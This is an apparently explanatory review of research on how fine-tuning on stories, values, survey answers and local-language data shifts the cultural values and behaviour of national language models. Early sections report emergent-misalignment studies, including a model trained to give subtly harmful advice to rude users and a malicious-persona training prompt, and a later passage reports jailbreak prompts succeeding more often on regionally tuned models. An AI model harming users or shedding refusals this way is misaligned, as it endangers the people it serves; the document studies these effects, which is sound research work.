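National teams often train on literature and journalism, in which the model isn't speaking as itself. *Story Imprinting* (2026) tested whether traits of human characters in such text pass to the assistant. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories in which one person advises another. In 100 of the stories, the adviser is insulted and starts giving subtly harmful advice. The tuned model gave subtly harmful advice in 16 percent of ordinary conversations in which the user became rude, and never when the user stayed polite. A model trained on only the harmless stories did so in 0.9 percent of conversations with rude users.

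The assistant also picked up preferences that no character stated. In another set of stories, the adviser always gave good help with spreadsheets, but the narrator described body language that suggested the adviser liked or disliked the work. The researchers asked Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open-weight model, to choose between a spreadsheet task and comforting someone. It chose the spreadsheet 66 percent of the time after stories about advisers who liked spreadsheets, 16 percent after stories about advisers who disliked them, and 43 percent after neutral stories. The stories about advisers who liked spreadsheets also made it more likely to choose logic puzzles over finding someone a comforting film or book, though no story mentioned either task.

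The assistant picked up more habits from characters who resembled it. In one experiment, helpful characters started talking about bees when told not to do something, and dismissive characters started talking about crows, or vice versa. The assistant picked up the helpful characters' habit in about 50 percent of conversations and the dismissive characters' habit in about 10 percent. When a system prompt told the assistant to be dismissive, the pattern reversed.

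The characters' social background also affected which traits the assistant adopted. The researchers wrote stories in which a university's name appeared on clothing or mugs, and filled in either an elite university or a less prestigious one. The assistant adopted the elite characters' odd habits 49.6 percent of the time and the others' 21.7 percent. In stories about moral philosophy, some characters gave priority to future generations and others to people alive today. When the elite characters favoured future generations, 54.8 percent of the model's open-ended answers did too. That share was 27.5 percent when the universities were assigned at random and 21.1 percent when the elite characters favoured people alive today.

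If this carries over to culture, a model trained on Indonesian fiction may adopt the views of a Jakarta doctor more readily than those of a village grandmother, even if both appear equally often. Mere exposure to a subject can also have a large effect. When asked to choose between charities, the original model favoured the future-focused one 16.3 percent of the time. After training on stories with randomly assigned universities, it did so 69.2 percent of the time, although the stories included arguments from both sides.

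These results fit the persona selection model less neatly than emergent misalignment does. Writing about a saboteur does not make an author a saboteur, so a story written on request should reveal little about the assistant's own character. A sudden interest in bees is also unlikely to belong to any persona from pretraining. The researchers propose that the model's internal state during a conversation with a rude user resembles its state at the same point in the stories, and that this resemblance leads to the same behaviour. In early tests, stories about AI characters did not have a significantly greater effect than stories about people.

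The form of the training text also matters. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, searched a million web documents for text that activated the features behind misalignment, and found many stories of villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably misalign the models, but fine-tuning on synthetic questions and answers based on the same content did. A national team may therefore get more unwanted side effects from a small synthetic instruction dataset than from a large newspaper archive. The stories in *Story Imprinting* were also synthetic, and in most experiments the assistant wrote them in reply to a user.

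### Sixty-six values, one at a time

The villain and bee examples don't show how ordinary values affect one another. The most systematic evidence on this comes from Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*. They took 66 values, such as avoiding a preachy tone and respecting users' choices, from the document in which Anthropic describes how its Claude models should behave. For each value, they generated 5,000 prompts with answers that expressed it, removed unsuitable answers, and used the rest for SFT on four base models from the Olmo and Qwen families. For the 49 values with enough preference data, they also trained models with DPO on 4,000 pairs per value.

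They then tested every model on 11,188 situations in which two values conflict. If a model acts in line with a value at rate a before training and a′ after it, the effect is

G = (a′ − a) / (1 − a) if a′ ≥ a,

G = (a′ − a) / a if a′ < a.

Suppose training on honesty raises the rate at which a model respects users' choices from 40 to 70 percent. Then G is 0.5, because the training has closed half of the gap to 100 percent. A fall from 40 to 20 percent would give −0.5. In each situation the model must choose between two values, so a gain for one tends to be a loss for another, and the test itself produces some of the negative effects.

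Similarity between the written descriptions of values was a poor guide to which values change together, and its correlation with the measured effects was only 0.05. Liu and colleagues predicted the effects much better by having a base model process answers that supported or opposed each value and comparing its internal activations. The best of these methods reached a correlation of 0.45, while the highest possible for any similarity measure was about 0.89. So a team that wants to teach a model respect for elders can't tell from the phrase what else will change, but it could get a rough idea by measuring activations before training.

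Training a different base model on the same trait may have similar side effects. The similarities between values, measured from activations, had an average correlation of 0.84 across the models and training methods. This is limited evidence about culture, because the 66 values concern how an assistant should behave and don't include piety or filial duty.

Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026), in *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, trained eight models on 15 values separately and found some side effects. Training on any of the values, even privacy or legality, made the models' language more validating towards users. Training for creativity made them refuse fewer harmful requests than training for violence or deception did. However, the models also had a prompt naming the value during these tests, so training alone may have weaker effects. Another model labelled the preferred answers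 in the training data and found about five of the 15 values in each, so some of the apparent spillover may come from other values in that data.

### Changing what the same examples teach

If side effects depend on what the training examples suggest about the speaker, a different context should change them. Tan and colleagues tested this by adding the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the insecure-code examples during training and removing it afterwards. The model still learned to write insecure code, but it gave far fewer malicious answers elsewhere. The same instruction also reduced the side effects of training on the unpopular tastes. For insecure code, an instruction saying that the model's code often contains a subtle error reduced them too, but a similarly worded one that didn't mention errors did not.

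On the persona account, an assistant that follows an instruction to be evil reveals little about its usual character. Tan and colleagues offer an explanation without personas, in which the instruction makes the unwanted behaviour more probable from the start, so training puts less pressure on the model to change in general. Some system prompts could still bring out the misalignment later, so the method mostly suppresses the trait in the model's default behaviour rather than removing it.

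Earlier training can also supply the context. Tan and colleagues first taught a Qwen model to answer in capital letters when told "You are Alice" and in Spanish when told "You are Bob". They then trained it on Spanish answers in capitals. When the training prompts included "You are Bob", the model mostly did not adopt Spanish as a general habit. "You are Alice" did less to prevent a general habit of using capitals, so the method is not very dependable.

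In *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026), Li and colleagues trained models for a similar purpose on synthetic documents about a model that follows a written specification of good behaviour. They did this before fine-tuning. According to Liu and colleagues, this was meant to help training on one principle generalise to the whole specification. A national team could similarly start by training a model on documents which explain that Indonesians of every faith share certain manners. The same examples of etiquette might then affect the model's religious views less, though this extrapolates from work on assistant behaviour.

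### A hypothetical case: table manners and religion

Suppose an Indonesian team fine-tunes a model only on questions about hospitality, such as when to start eating and how to refuse a second helping. The base model has two relevant personas, a secular host with a weight of 0.8 and a devout host with a weight of 0.2. The devout host is twice as likely to give the answers the team wants. By Bayes' rule, three examples raise the odds of the devout host from 0.25 to 2, and so its weight from 0.2 to 0.67. (Real training moves in much smaller steps.)

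Now suppose a user asks whether to marry someone of another faith. The secular host advises against it 20 percent of the time and the devout host 80 percent. The share of answers that advise against it rises from

0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32

to

0.33 × 0.2 + 0.67 × 0.8 = 0.60,

although none of the examples mentioned religion. A ministry that had checked only the model's table manners would have no idea that this had happened, and the new advice might suit a Balinese Hindu or a Christian in Flores even less than the old.

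No published study appears to have tested directly whether training on etiquette or food changes a model's religious or political answers. One of the closest is *Figurative and Cultural Knowledge in LLMs* (2026), which fine-tuned models on Arabic proverbs and poetry and then tested their knowledge of Arab culture, not their values. The side effects were uneven, with no change in overall accuracy but 18 improvements and only 3 declines on food questions.

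A direct test would need a control model trained on similar questions with no local content, such as questions about repairing bicycles. Choenni and colleagues' work on news and scripture showed that almost any further training can change survey answers. Adilazuarda and colleagues found that training on survey answers about values also changed accuracy on a general knowledge test, lowering it for a base Llama model and raising it for the instruction-tuned version. The team could also prevent some side effects by adding training examples of the religious and political answers it wants to keep. The unchanged ratings probably had a similar effect for Nie and colleagues.

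### Persona or shared features?

Even a clear shift in the religious answers wouldn't prove that the model had adopted a devout persona. A model may use the same internal feature for respect towards elders when it explains who eats first and when it advises whether a daughter should obey her parents. Training on table manners could strengthen that feature and change both answers, whatever persona the model has adopted. Dang and colleagues saw a similar effect without any training. When they steered Gemma along the self-expression axis, its answers to legal dilemmas moved by 2.3 on the other axis, which concerns religion and tradition. But steering can also induce a persona, so this result doesn't show whether a shared feature or a persona caused the shift.

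The two explanations make different predictions about other personas. If training on manners only makes a devout host more likely, it has changed the weights of the personas, and the model should give the same religious answers as before when it plays a secular Swede, provided the prompt is strong enough. If training has strengthened a shared feature, it has changed the personas' answer rates, and the Swede should become more devout too.

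Another test could use the fill-in-the-blank method from *Story Imprinting*. Researchers could write two sets of stories in which a character says identical lines about table manners, but wears a religious symbol in one set and a football shirt in the other. If the model's answers about religion depend on which set it was trained on, then the association between the manners and a kind of speaker matters. If the answers shift equally after training on either set, the manners themselves are probably responsible.

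Costa and Vicente came close to running the first test with their misaligned models. They had each model play 100 personas and answer 30 moral questions ten times per persona. The share of GPT-4o's answers at either end of the scale rose from 19 percent to 73 percent after training on insecure code, and to 48 percent after training on secure code. Across the four models, the differences between personas grew by 70 percent on average, so the personas had not all become the same malicious character. In the one model examined internally, the personas' representations also varied along fewer dimensions than before.

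Training on insecure code therefore seems to have changed the other characters as well as the default one, which selection alone can't explain. Some of the damage came from fine-tuning in general. Training on insecure code made a persona's answers to the same question 75 percent less consistent, but training on secure code also made them 60 percent less consistent. If etiquette training has a similar effect, a secular Swedish persona's answers about religion could change just because the model has become worse at playing the persona.

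## How much local data does it take to shift a model's defaults?

The number of training examples alone is a poor measure of how much a model could learn about a country. Ziaei trained a model on 100,000 survey answers, but these covered only 15 questions. Another study used 1,180 answers to 236 questions. This dataset was 85 times smaller but covered far more topics. The training stage also matters. If those 1,180 examples average 100 tokens each, GoTo's continued pretraining used about 550,000 times as much text.

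The amount of data needed also depends on what a team wants the model to do. Repeating trained answers to trained questions is the easiest goal. Answering new survey questions is harder, and giving open-ended advice or making decisions is probably harder still. LIMA's 1,000 examples were enough to teach a model an assistant's manner. Nie and colleagues changed how models rated conformity with survey items drawn from a set of 594 statements, but the models' judgments on real conflicts moved slightly in the wrong direction.

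Most studies of cultural fine-tuning name a country or describe a person in every test question, so they measure how much training improves role play rather than how far it shifts the model's defaults.

### Training a model on its own answers

Xu, Leng and colleagues (2024) used no local answers in *Self-Pluralising Culture Alignment for Large Language Models*. Their method, CultureSPA, started with 260 questions from the World Values Survey. They had the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B write about 12,850 similar questions and answer each one 19 times, once with "your own set of values" and once as a person from each of 18 countries. They kept a country's answer only if it differed from the one the model gave with its own values. This left 62,127 examples, or 27 percent of the answers given for a named country. They trained the model with LoRA to give these answers when the prompt named the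 country.

On the original 260 questions, the average match with the countries' majority answers rose from 66.22 to 67.29 out of 100. Kenya and Nigeria gained more than two points each, while Germany, China, Ethiopia and New Zealand lost a little.

Any such gain favours the selection account, because the model saw survey questions in training but no respondent's answers, so it must already have been able to produce whatever it got right about Kenyans. Prompting also did as well as the training. Naming the country and adding five real survey answers gave 67.33 without fine-tuning, and asking the model to think about similar and different cultures gave 67.50.

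The support is limited, though. Since the training data left out every answer that stayed the same, the model could have learned more crudely to give an unusual answer whenever a country is named. The gain may also be unreliable. In *ACE-Align*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested CultureSPA on two other models, using a different score. It changed Llama 3.1 8B's results by between −0.01 and 0.36 points and lowered Qwen3 8B's by about 2 points.

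### Fifty questions in many wordings

An earlier method, *CultureLLM* (2024), expanded 50 samples from the World Values Survey into a larger training set by rewording each question without changing its meaning and pairing each new version with the original answer. The researchers fine-tuned one model for each of nine cultures and another for all nine together. Fine-tuning a model through OpenAI's service cost about $6.

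A team that writes 20 versions of each of 50 questions has 1,000 examples but still only 50 facts about what people in the culture think. The extra versions can help a model give the same answer however a question is phrased, which is useful given how much wording affects survey answers. On a new topic, the model still has to infer the culture's outlook from what it already knows.

The method also assumes that people's opinions are consistent with their behaviour. Yao and colleagues give reason to doubt this. They found that people's questionnaire answers barely helped to predict which values they put first in concrete situations. CultureLLM still improved results on tasks such as detecting offensive language. Luo and colleagues trained models on survey answers but left out the rewordings, which are the method's main idea. Llama 3.1 8B's score fell by about a point and Qwen3 8B's rose by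 0.6.

### Fewer than 1,200 examples

Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026), in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, tried to correct a model where its answers were furthest from real people's. They described 63 types of people from China, Slovakia and the United States by sex, age and education. They asked three models how important God is in that person's life on a scale from 1 to 10, repeating the question 100 times for each type. Slovakia stood in for Poland, which the survey's latest wave did not cover.

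One of the models was Bielik, a Polish model with 11 billion parameters. The five types it matched worst were all American. For American men aged 30 to 49 with a medium education, it answered 5 in 90 percent of cases, whereas 37 percent of the real men answered 10. The researchers used LoRA to train Bielik on these five types' most common answers to 236 questions unrelated to religion. Training on the resulting 1,180 examples took 13.6 minutes on one graphics processor.

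Bielik's answers about God then moved closer to those of all five groups. The average Wasserstein distance fell 16.8 percent, from about 3.1 to 2.6 points on the ten-point scale. At first sight, this is what we would expect from selection, because answers about politics and family seem to have brought out an American persona with matching religious views.

The answers for other groups don't fit that explanation well. Bielik moved further from 20 of the 23 Chinese types, and the distance for all 23 grew by 50.2 percent on average. It moved closer to 20 of the 23 Slovak types, whose answers about God are similar to Americans'. After training, the five worst-matched types were all Chinese, and four of them were over 65. Across all 63 types, the average distance (rescaled to 0–1) rose slightly, from about 0.23 to 0.245.

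Training on data from Americans made the model portray Chinese pensioners as more religious. This counts against the selection account, because the prompt already described each pensioner fully, and selection should therefore have changed the answers little.

The same method failed on Qwen3 4B. After training on 1,003 answers from five Chinese groups, the model was 13.9 percent further from those groups and 13.5 percent closer to Americans. Czolgowski and Iyasele suggest that the model may have been too small, or that its earlier preference training resisted the change. A simpler possibility is that training on survey answers caused a general shift towards higher numbers, whoever gave the answers. The results for both models fit this explanation, although Bielik was trained on answers from religious Americans and Qwen on answers from mostly secular Chinese. A control model trained on another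 country's answers would test it. Without one, an improvement on a single question is weak evidence that Bielik learned anything about Americans.

### New groups, familiar questions

Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a much larger dataset from one country in *Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?* They divided 2,012 Singaporean survey respondents into 98 overlapping groups by sex, age, ethnicity and religion, and recorded each group's most common answer to 214 questions. They trained seven open models on 10,700 examples from 50 of the groups and tested them on 10,177 examples from the other 48. Their average accuracy rose from 45.0 to 62.4 percent, and four of the seven scored more than eight points above GPT-4.1, which got 57.4 percent without this training.

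The test used new groups but repeated the training questions. On 49 of the 214 questions, every group had the same most common answer, so a model could get these right by remembering one answer per question. The test groups also contained many of the same people as the training groups. Indian Hindus were tested as an unseen group, but they made up 109 of the survey's 111 Hindus, who were a training group. Similarly, the 227 Malay Muslims in the test were nearly all of the 236 Malays in the training data. The study therefore shows that about 10,000 examples can teach a model many of a country's survey answers, but not whether the model would answer a new question as Singaporeans do.

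Tan and colleagues also had the models answer in their own words, and another model judged whether these answers expressed the group's values better than GPT-4.1's did. The share judged better rose by only 2.2 percentage points on average, and several of the changes in individual models were not statistically significant. The largest gain was 8.2 points, for the Southeast Asian model Sailor2, whose survey accuracy had risen from 35.6 to 72.0 percent. Learning survey answers carried over only weakly to ordinary writing, as expected under the format-bound account.

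Training helped some groups less than others. The gap in accuracy between the best- and worst-matched groups narrowed, but the gap in error size widened. Malays aged 55 to 64 had the second-lowest accuracy of the 13 combinations of age and ethnicity before training and the lowest afterward.

### Testing on a different survey

Luo and colleagues come closer to testing new questions. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on World Values Survey data from 14 countries, with about 22,000 respondents in all. Their method, ACE-Align, first trains the model on each group's most common answer. It then teaches the model how answers change when one of four attributes does: gender, education, marital status or living in a town rather than the countryside. If the attribute changes the share of answers at or below option k by ΔF(k), training reduces

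d = (1/K) Σ |ΔF_model(k) − ΔF_people(k)|,

where K is the number of options. Suppose 60 percent of a country's urban women accept divorce and 40 percent of its rural women do. The second stage teaches the model the difference of 20 points, while the first teaches it which answer is most common in each group.

For the 11 countries outside Africa, with one attribute given, training raised the score on a held-out part of the same survey from 78.9 to 87.6 out of 100. On a separate survey, the International Social Survey Programme, it raised the score from 83.0 to 86.7. These gains closed 41 percent of the gap to a perfect score on the first survey and 22 percent on the second.

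The paper also reports tests under "low-resource conditions", but these did not use less data. In one, the model kept its gains when portraying combinations of attributes left out of training, such as married, college-educated women in towns. In another, the researchers compared richer countries with countries that have less text online. The average gap between the two groups fell from 2.53 to 0.85 points on the second survey. A country with little online text can therefore benefit from survey training, but it remains unclear how few respondents would be enough.

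The training objective made a large difference. With one attribute given, training only on the most common answers lowered the average score across all 14 countries by 0.95 points. Training only on the differences between groups raised it by 1.43, and doing both raised it by 4.62. DPO on the survey data raised it by 0.31, and PPO lowered it by 0.83. The score compares whole distributions, so it penalises training that teaches one answer per group. But a national team that considers only how many examples it needs could easily overlook the training objective, which matters more.

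### Conversations instead of survey answers

In *Cultural Learning-Based Culture Adaptation of Language Models*, Liu, Korhonen and Gurevych (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B on simulated conversations, without using any survey answers. Llama 3.1 70B played people from five countries in everyday situations, such as a mentor and a student discussing a project, and a model noted the intention behind each remark. After training on the conversations and notes, the 8B model matched 39.7 percent of individual respondents' answers to 44 survey questions, up from 31.6 percent. Training on mathematics problems in the same format brought it to about 33 percent, so additional training by itself explains only a small part of the gain.

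A change learned from conversations carried over to a survey, which counts against the strict view that fine-tuning affects only the format it was trained on. However, when Qwen2.5 7B was tested in English, the method did not bring its answers closer to those of the survey respondents. The training data also came from a larger American model's portrayal of each country, so the experiment resembles CultureSPA more than training on what local people say.

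### The studies side by side

The gains in the table use different scores and tests, so they can't form a single curve of improvement against data.

| Study | Model | Training data | Test | Gain | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | 62,127 of its own answers, 18 countries | 260 survey questions | 1.07 points | Four countries slightly worse; mathematics down 1.4 points |
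| *CultureLLM* | OpenAI model | 50 survey samples, reworded | Tasks such as detecting offensive language | Better results | Not comparable with the other rows |
| Czolgowski and Iyasele | Bielik 11B | 1,180 answers, five American groups | One new question | Distance down 16.8% | Chinese groups 50.2% further away |
| Czolgowski and Iyasele | Qwen3 4B | 1,003 answers, five Chinese groups | One new question | None; distance up 13.9% | Americans 13.5% closer |
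| Tan and colleagues | Seven open models | 10,700 answers, 50 Singaporean groups | Same questions, 48 other groups | 17.4 points of accuracy | Wider gap in error size |
| Luo and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | Survey data from about 22,000 people | A different survey, 11 countries | 3.7 points | Smaller gap between richer and poorer countries |
| Liu and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | Simulated conversations, five countries | 44 survey questions | 8.1 points of accuracy | No gain in English for Qwen2.5 7B |

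All these tests except CultureLLM's named a country or described a person, so they didn't measure the models' defaults. The best evidence on defaults still comes from Bhatia and colleagues, whose models' stances on immigration shifted within roughly the first 69,000 training conversations. That figure is an upper limit on the data needed for the shift, and the conversations weren't chosen to represent any country.

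### Changing only the amount

Xu and colleagues varied the amount of data while keeping the method the same. They trained on random subsets of their dataset, both with one model for all 18 countries and with a separate model for each.

| Share of the data | Examples in total | One model for all | Separate models |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 66.22 | 66.22 |
| 20% | about 12,400 | 65.52 | 66.19 |
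| 40% | about 24,900 | 66.47 | 65.75 |
| 60% | about 37,300 | 66.56 | 66.23 |
| 80% | about 49,700 | 66.63 | 66.44 |
| 100% | 62,127 | 67.29 | 66.75 |

Training on the smallest amount of data made the shared model slightly worse than no training, and most of its gain came from the last fifth. Generating four times as many questions raised the score only to 67.53. Breadth mattered little in the one test of it. Generating the questions from 13 survey questions, one per topic, instead of 260 gave a score of 67.28.

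The lack of an early jump is not evidence against selection, because most of the selection had already happened through the country's name in the prompt. The scores for the separate models also rise and fall by almost half a point, which suggests that many of the differences are noise. The experiment added no new information about any country, so it can't show how much real local data a team needs.

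*CARE* (2025) varied the amount of human preference data about Chinese, Arab and Japanese culture. The data improved models of several sizes at every amount tested, but initially weak models gained little. The researchers conclude that a model needs basic knowledge of a culture before preference training can help, which fits the view that such training mainly elicits knowledge the model already has. They measured cultural awareness, not values, and Yao and colleagues warn that preference labels can fail to separate a response's values from its general quality.

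#### Continued pretraining or fine-tuning?

No published study appears to compare continued pretraining on local text with SFT on the same country's values, starting from the same model. The literature review in *Do Large Language Models Know Folktales?* (2025) lists many studies in which continued pretraining taught models about local cultures. *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* (2026) found that further pretraining on Japanese text raised one Llama model's scores on general tests in Japanese but lowered the scores of two Qwen models. These tests covered mathematics, general knowledge and Japanese culture, so they can't show whether a model's values changed.

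The Singapore study allows a rough comparison, which gives no sign of a large advantage from regional pretraining, though the models differ in too many other ways to settle the question. Before fine-tuning, the three Southeast Asian models averaged 44.2 percent accuracy, and the two general models of similar size averaged 47.8 percent. After fine-tuning, the averages were 68.6 and 67.3 percent. Tan and colleagues do suggest that regional pretraining gives a model a head start, because one of the three regional models, SEA-LION, had the highest accuracy of the open models before fine-tuning.

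A proper experiment would train copies of one base model on, say, 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 local examples, with each set containing the smaller ones. It would vary the number of topics separately and keep the number of training steps the same, since more data usually means longer training. At each size, researchers would train a control copy on another country's answers. To compare training stages, they would train one copy on newspaper articles and another on questions and answers drawn from those articles, with equal numbers of tokens and the same post-training afterwards. They would then test every copy on questions from the training data, new questions and requests for advice, both with a country named and without.

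They would also have to repeat each run. Xu and colleagues saw a gain of 0.24 points from four times as much data. If scores from identical runs had a standard deviation of 0.4 points, researchers would need about 22 runs at each size for a difference of 0.24 points to be twice its standard error. Four sizes would take 88 runs, which one graphics processor could finish in about 20 hours if each run were as short as Bielik's.

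## Do national models built on foreign bases answer like the people they serve?

National teams mostly train their models on local-language text and instructions, and seldom on survey answers, so their models can be used to test whether training on a language also teaches the values of its speakers. India is a good test case because several Indian models have known foreign bases and Indian opinion has been surveyed on a large scale. *Fluent but Foreign* (Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues, 2026) compared six Indian models (Sarvam-M, Nanda, Krutrim-2, Airavata, Aryabhatta and Gajendra) with six global ones, including GPT-4o and versions of Llama, Gemma and Mistral. The Indian models have 7 to 24 billion parameters, and all twelve models are now a few generations old.

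The team first asked the models the ten questions used for the cultural map. It told them not to refuse and tried up to ten times to get a usable answer, which avoided the refusals that left the Arabic model AceGPT without a position in Nguyen and Ahmad's study. With the default prompt, every Indian model was farther from India on the map than the average American was. When the prompts included an Indian identity, the global models moved 20 percent closer to India and the Indian models only 6 percent, but at least one Indian model was no longer farther from India than the average American.

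Ten questions are a thin basis for this, given how much the tone of a prompt can change a model's position.

### Ninety-four questions that divide Indians and Americans

The second test used 94 questions from Pew's international surveys on which Indians and Americans differ. Agarwal and colleagues measured how similar each model's distribution of answers was to each country's, and combined the two similarities into one score:

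score = [Sim(model, India) − Sim(model, US)] / [1 − Sim(India, US)].

The denominator is the largest possible difference, so the score runs from −1 for a model that answers exactly like Americans to 1 for one that answers exactly like Indians.

Suppose 70 percent of Indians and 30 percent of Americans answer "yes" to a question, and everyone else answers "no". By the similarity measure of Durmus and colleagues, the two countries have a similarity of 0.655. A model that always answers "no" has a similarity of 0.298 to Indians and 0.589 to Americans, so its score is

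(0.298 − 0.589) / (1 − 0.655) = −0.84.

A model that gives each answer half the time has a similarity of about 0.83 to both countries and a score of 0. Its answers seem much closer to those of Indians than the first model's do, although it may contain no information about them.

Sarvam-M scored −0.22, a moderate lean towards Americans. The table compares four Indian models with the global models they were built on. Each cell gives the global model's result first, then the Indian model's. The last two columns show the share of correct answers about Indian culture and etiquette, where random guessing would give 25 and 33 percent respectively.

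| Global and Indian model | Similarity to Indians | Similarity to Americans | Culture | Etiquette |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, Airavata | 0.47, 0.58 | 0.51, 0.59 | 57%, 52% | 36%, 36% |
| Llama 2 7B, Gajendra | 0.47, 0.61 | 0.51, 0.61 | 57%, 45% | 36%, 37% |
| Gemma 7B, Aryabhatta | 0.23, 0.59 | 0.34, 0.57 | 50%, 53% | 48%, 38% |
| Mistral 3.1 24B, Sarvam-M | 0.33, 0.44 | 0.43, 0.55 | 81%, 79% | 61%, 35% |

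These figures are more favourable to the Indian models than the paper's conclusion that regional training fails to bring models closer to Indian values. All four Indian models compared with their global base models were more similar to Indians than those bases were, and three of the four leaned less towards Americans. Americans' similarity to Indians on these questions was 0.48, and four of the six Indian models scored higher. The claim that an American is a better guide to Indian values than any Indian model therefore holds on the map but not on these questions.

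But similarity to Americans rose as well, as it would if the Indian models spread their answers more evenly. There is good reason to suspect this. Indian teams often started from raw base models, while Agarwal and colleagues compared the resulting models with the instruction-tuned versions, because the tests require a model to follow instructions. Google's post-training may have made Gemma concentrate its answers on one option per question, which lowers its similarity to any divided population. Aryabhatta may never have had that training, in which case Indian data explains little of its higher scores. Publishing how evenly each model spread its answers would help settle this.

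The language of the questions also mattered. Sarvam-M's similarity to Indians was 0.11 below its similarity to Americans in English, but only 0.05 below in Hindi. Nanda went from 0.07 below in English to 0.01 above in Hindi, though differences of one or two hundredths are too small to count as a lean. Krutrim-2 was 0.11 below in both languages. The Hindi results suggest that an English-only survey makes some of these models look more American than a Hindi-speaking user would find them.

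### Manners and essays

The results for facts and etiquette are harder to dismiss. Only Aryabhatta gained on questions about Indian culture, by 2.6 points, and it lost 8.5 points on the American ones. Sarvam-M had the largest loss, 26 points on etiquette. When asked whether it was acceptable in India for a dinner guest to pass the salt with only the left hand, Mistral correctly answered no and Sarvam-M answered yes. There were only 46 questions on Indian culture and 29 on etiquette, so a few answers can change a score by several points, but they are unlikely to explain a 26-point loss.

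Agarwal and colleagues also asked 115 Indians to write about a favourite festival, food and public figure, and to write an email asking their boss for a holiday. Some wrote alone, and others had suggestions from GPT-4o or Sarvam-M. Essays written with Sarvam-M were slightly more similar to those Indians wrote alone (0.575) than essays written with GPT-4o were (0.559).

For festivals, Sarvam-M usually suggested Diwali, while GPT-4o suggested Christmas. But for food and public figures, 92 percent of Sarvam-M's first suggestions were not Indian, and included pizza, sushi and Oprah Winfrey. When one participant chose India's Independence Day, Sarvam-M suggested a barbecue, which is how Americans celebrate theirs. After the researchers told the model that it was helping an Indian user, all its first suggestions were Indian, but it still described the culture as an outsider would, calling food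 "spices that tell a story" and festivals joyous and vibrant. Essays written with these suggestions were no closer to natural Indian writing than essays written with its usual ones.

The essays are little evidence of how Sarvam-M would advise someone about a marriage, because a taste for sushi isn't a moral position. But they do test the model's default in ordinary writing, which surveys can't, and on that test the Indian model behaved much like the American one.

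### Thai and Nordic models

Chae and colleagues compared two other national models, Thailand's Typhoon and AI Sweden's Nordic model, with their base, Llama 3 8B. They used multiple-choice questions from sources such as citizenship tests and school exams. Typhoon answered 45.8 percent of the Thai questions correctly, and Llama answered 47.1 percent. On the Norwegian questions, the Nordic model got 61.4 percent and Llama 62.4 percent.

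Native speakers then rated the models' open-ended answers about local customs from 1 to 5.

| Language | Model | Fluency | Social and cultural fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thai | Llama 3 8B | 1.0 | 3.5 |
| Thai | Typhoon | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Norwegian | Llama 3 8B | 2.6 | 2.9 |
| Norwegian | Nordic model | 1.3 | 1.8 |

The Thai result is close to what the superficial alignment hypothesis predicts. Local training raised the model's Thai from incomprehensible to acceptable but did not improve its fit with Thai customs. The Nordic model got worse at both language and cultural fit, which looks more like a failed training run than evidence about values. With only 15 raters for six languages, a difference of half a point could reflect one person's taste. The tests also measured knowledge and tact more than moral views.

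Local training did weaken the refusals that Meta had built into Llama. Chae and colleagues sent each model 750 prompts designed to get around its refusals. The prompts succeeded 15.6 percent of the time with Llama 3 8B and two to three times as often with Typhoon and the Nordic model. So a national team can unintentionally remove some of the foreign developer's values without adding local ones.

### Why would an Indian model respond less to an Indian prompt?

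Indian models still lean towards American answers, which fits the hypothesis. Their weaker response to prompts about India fits less well with the selection account, in which local training only makes an Indian persona more likely. If that account were right, the model should start closer to India, and a prompt would then shift its answers less. On the map, the Indian models moved little but did not start close to India. A strong enough prompt should also still bring out the same Indian persona as before that training.

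Training may have changed the answers this persona gives, which would be an unwanted form of rewriting. It may also have made the models worse at using information in a prompt. Airavata and Gajendra stayed near chance on the etiquette questions for both countries, and their scores barely rose when the prompt stated the rule that applied. If a model doesn't use a stated rule about the left hand, it probably won't use a sentence about its nationality either.

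The comparison is also loose because the 20 and 6 percent are averages over two groups of different models, and only one group includes GPT-4o. On the 94 opinion questions, the same kind of prompt raised similarity to Indians by an average of only 0.014 for the global models in the published figures and 0.005 for the Indian ones. In Yao and colleagues' study, however, role play brought regional models closer to local people. The Indian result is therefore a fairly weak reason to doubt the simplest form of selection until someone compares each model with its own base under increasingly strong prompts.

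### Translated and machine-written training data

Much of this may come from the training data rather than from a limit on what fine-tuning can do. Agarwal and colleagues report that nearly all the Indian models used instruction data that was either translated from English or tiny compared with the pretraining data. The developers of Nanda, Airavata and Gajendra machine-translated English instruction sets into Hindi or other Indian languages and added limited original material, such as about 6,000 Hindi wikiHow articles.

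Translating a training example into Hindi doesn't change its advice. Suppose the answer in an English example is that a 25-year-old who quarrels with her parents should set boundaries and find her own flat. The Hindi version gives the same advice, and SFT makes that advice more probable after a Hindi question. Before this training, a Hindi question about parents might have produced an answer like those of the Hindi-speaking columnists and forum users in the pretraining text. Afterwards, the answer is more likely to resemble that of an American adviser who speaks Hindi. Thousands of such examples could successfully train the wrong values into a model, leaving it more fluent but no more Indian in its advice, and less responsive to cues that used to produce answers typical of Indian speakers.

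Machine-written data can carry foreign values in the same way, even when it is written directly in the local language. Yao and colleagues warn that the answers a model writes for a culture reflect the model's picture of that culture, including its stereotypes. They also found that models in role play lean towards a community's public image, and training on such answers would pass this on too. The Polish model Bielik shows that a narrow dataset can easily have effects its trainers did not plan.

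Training a model on local people's ratings does not guarantee that it will reflect their values. Yao and colleagues examined an existing set of conversations about values and controversial topics, in which people had explained why they preferred one response to another. Only 11.4 percent of the explanations mentioned agreement with the person's values, while 55.7 percent mentioned helpfulness and 29.5 percent factual accuracy. Even when the two responses differed most in the values they expressed, only 10.4 percent of the explanations mentioned values. An Indian company that pays Indians to compare responses may therefore learn mainly which responses they find useful.

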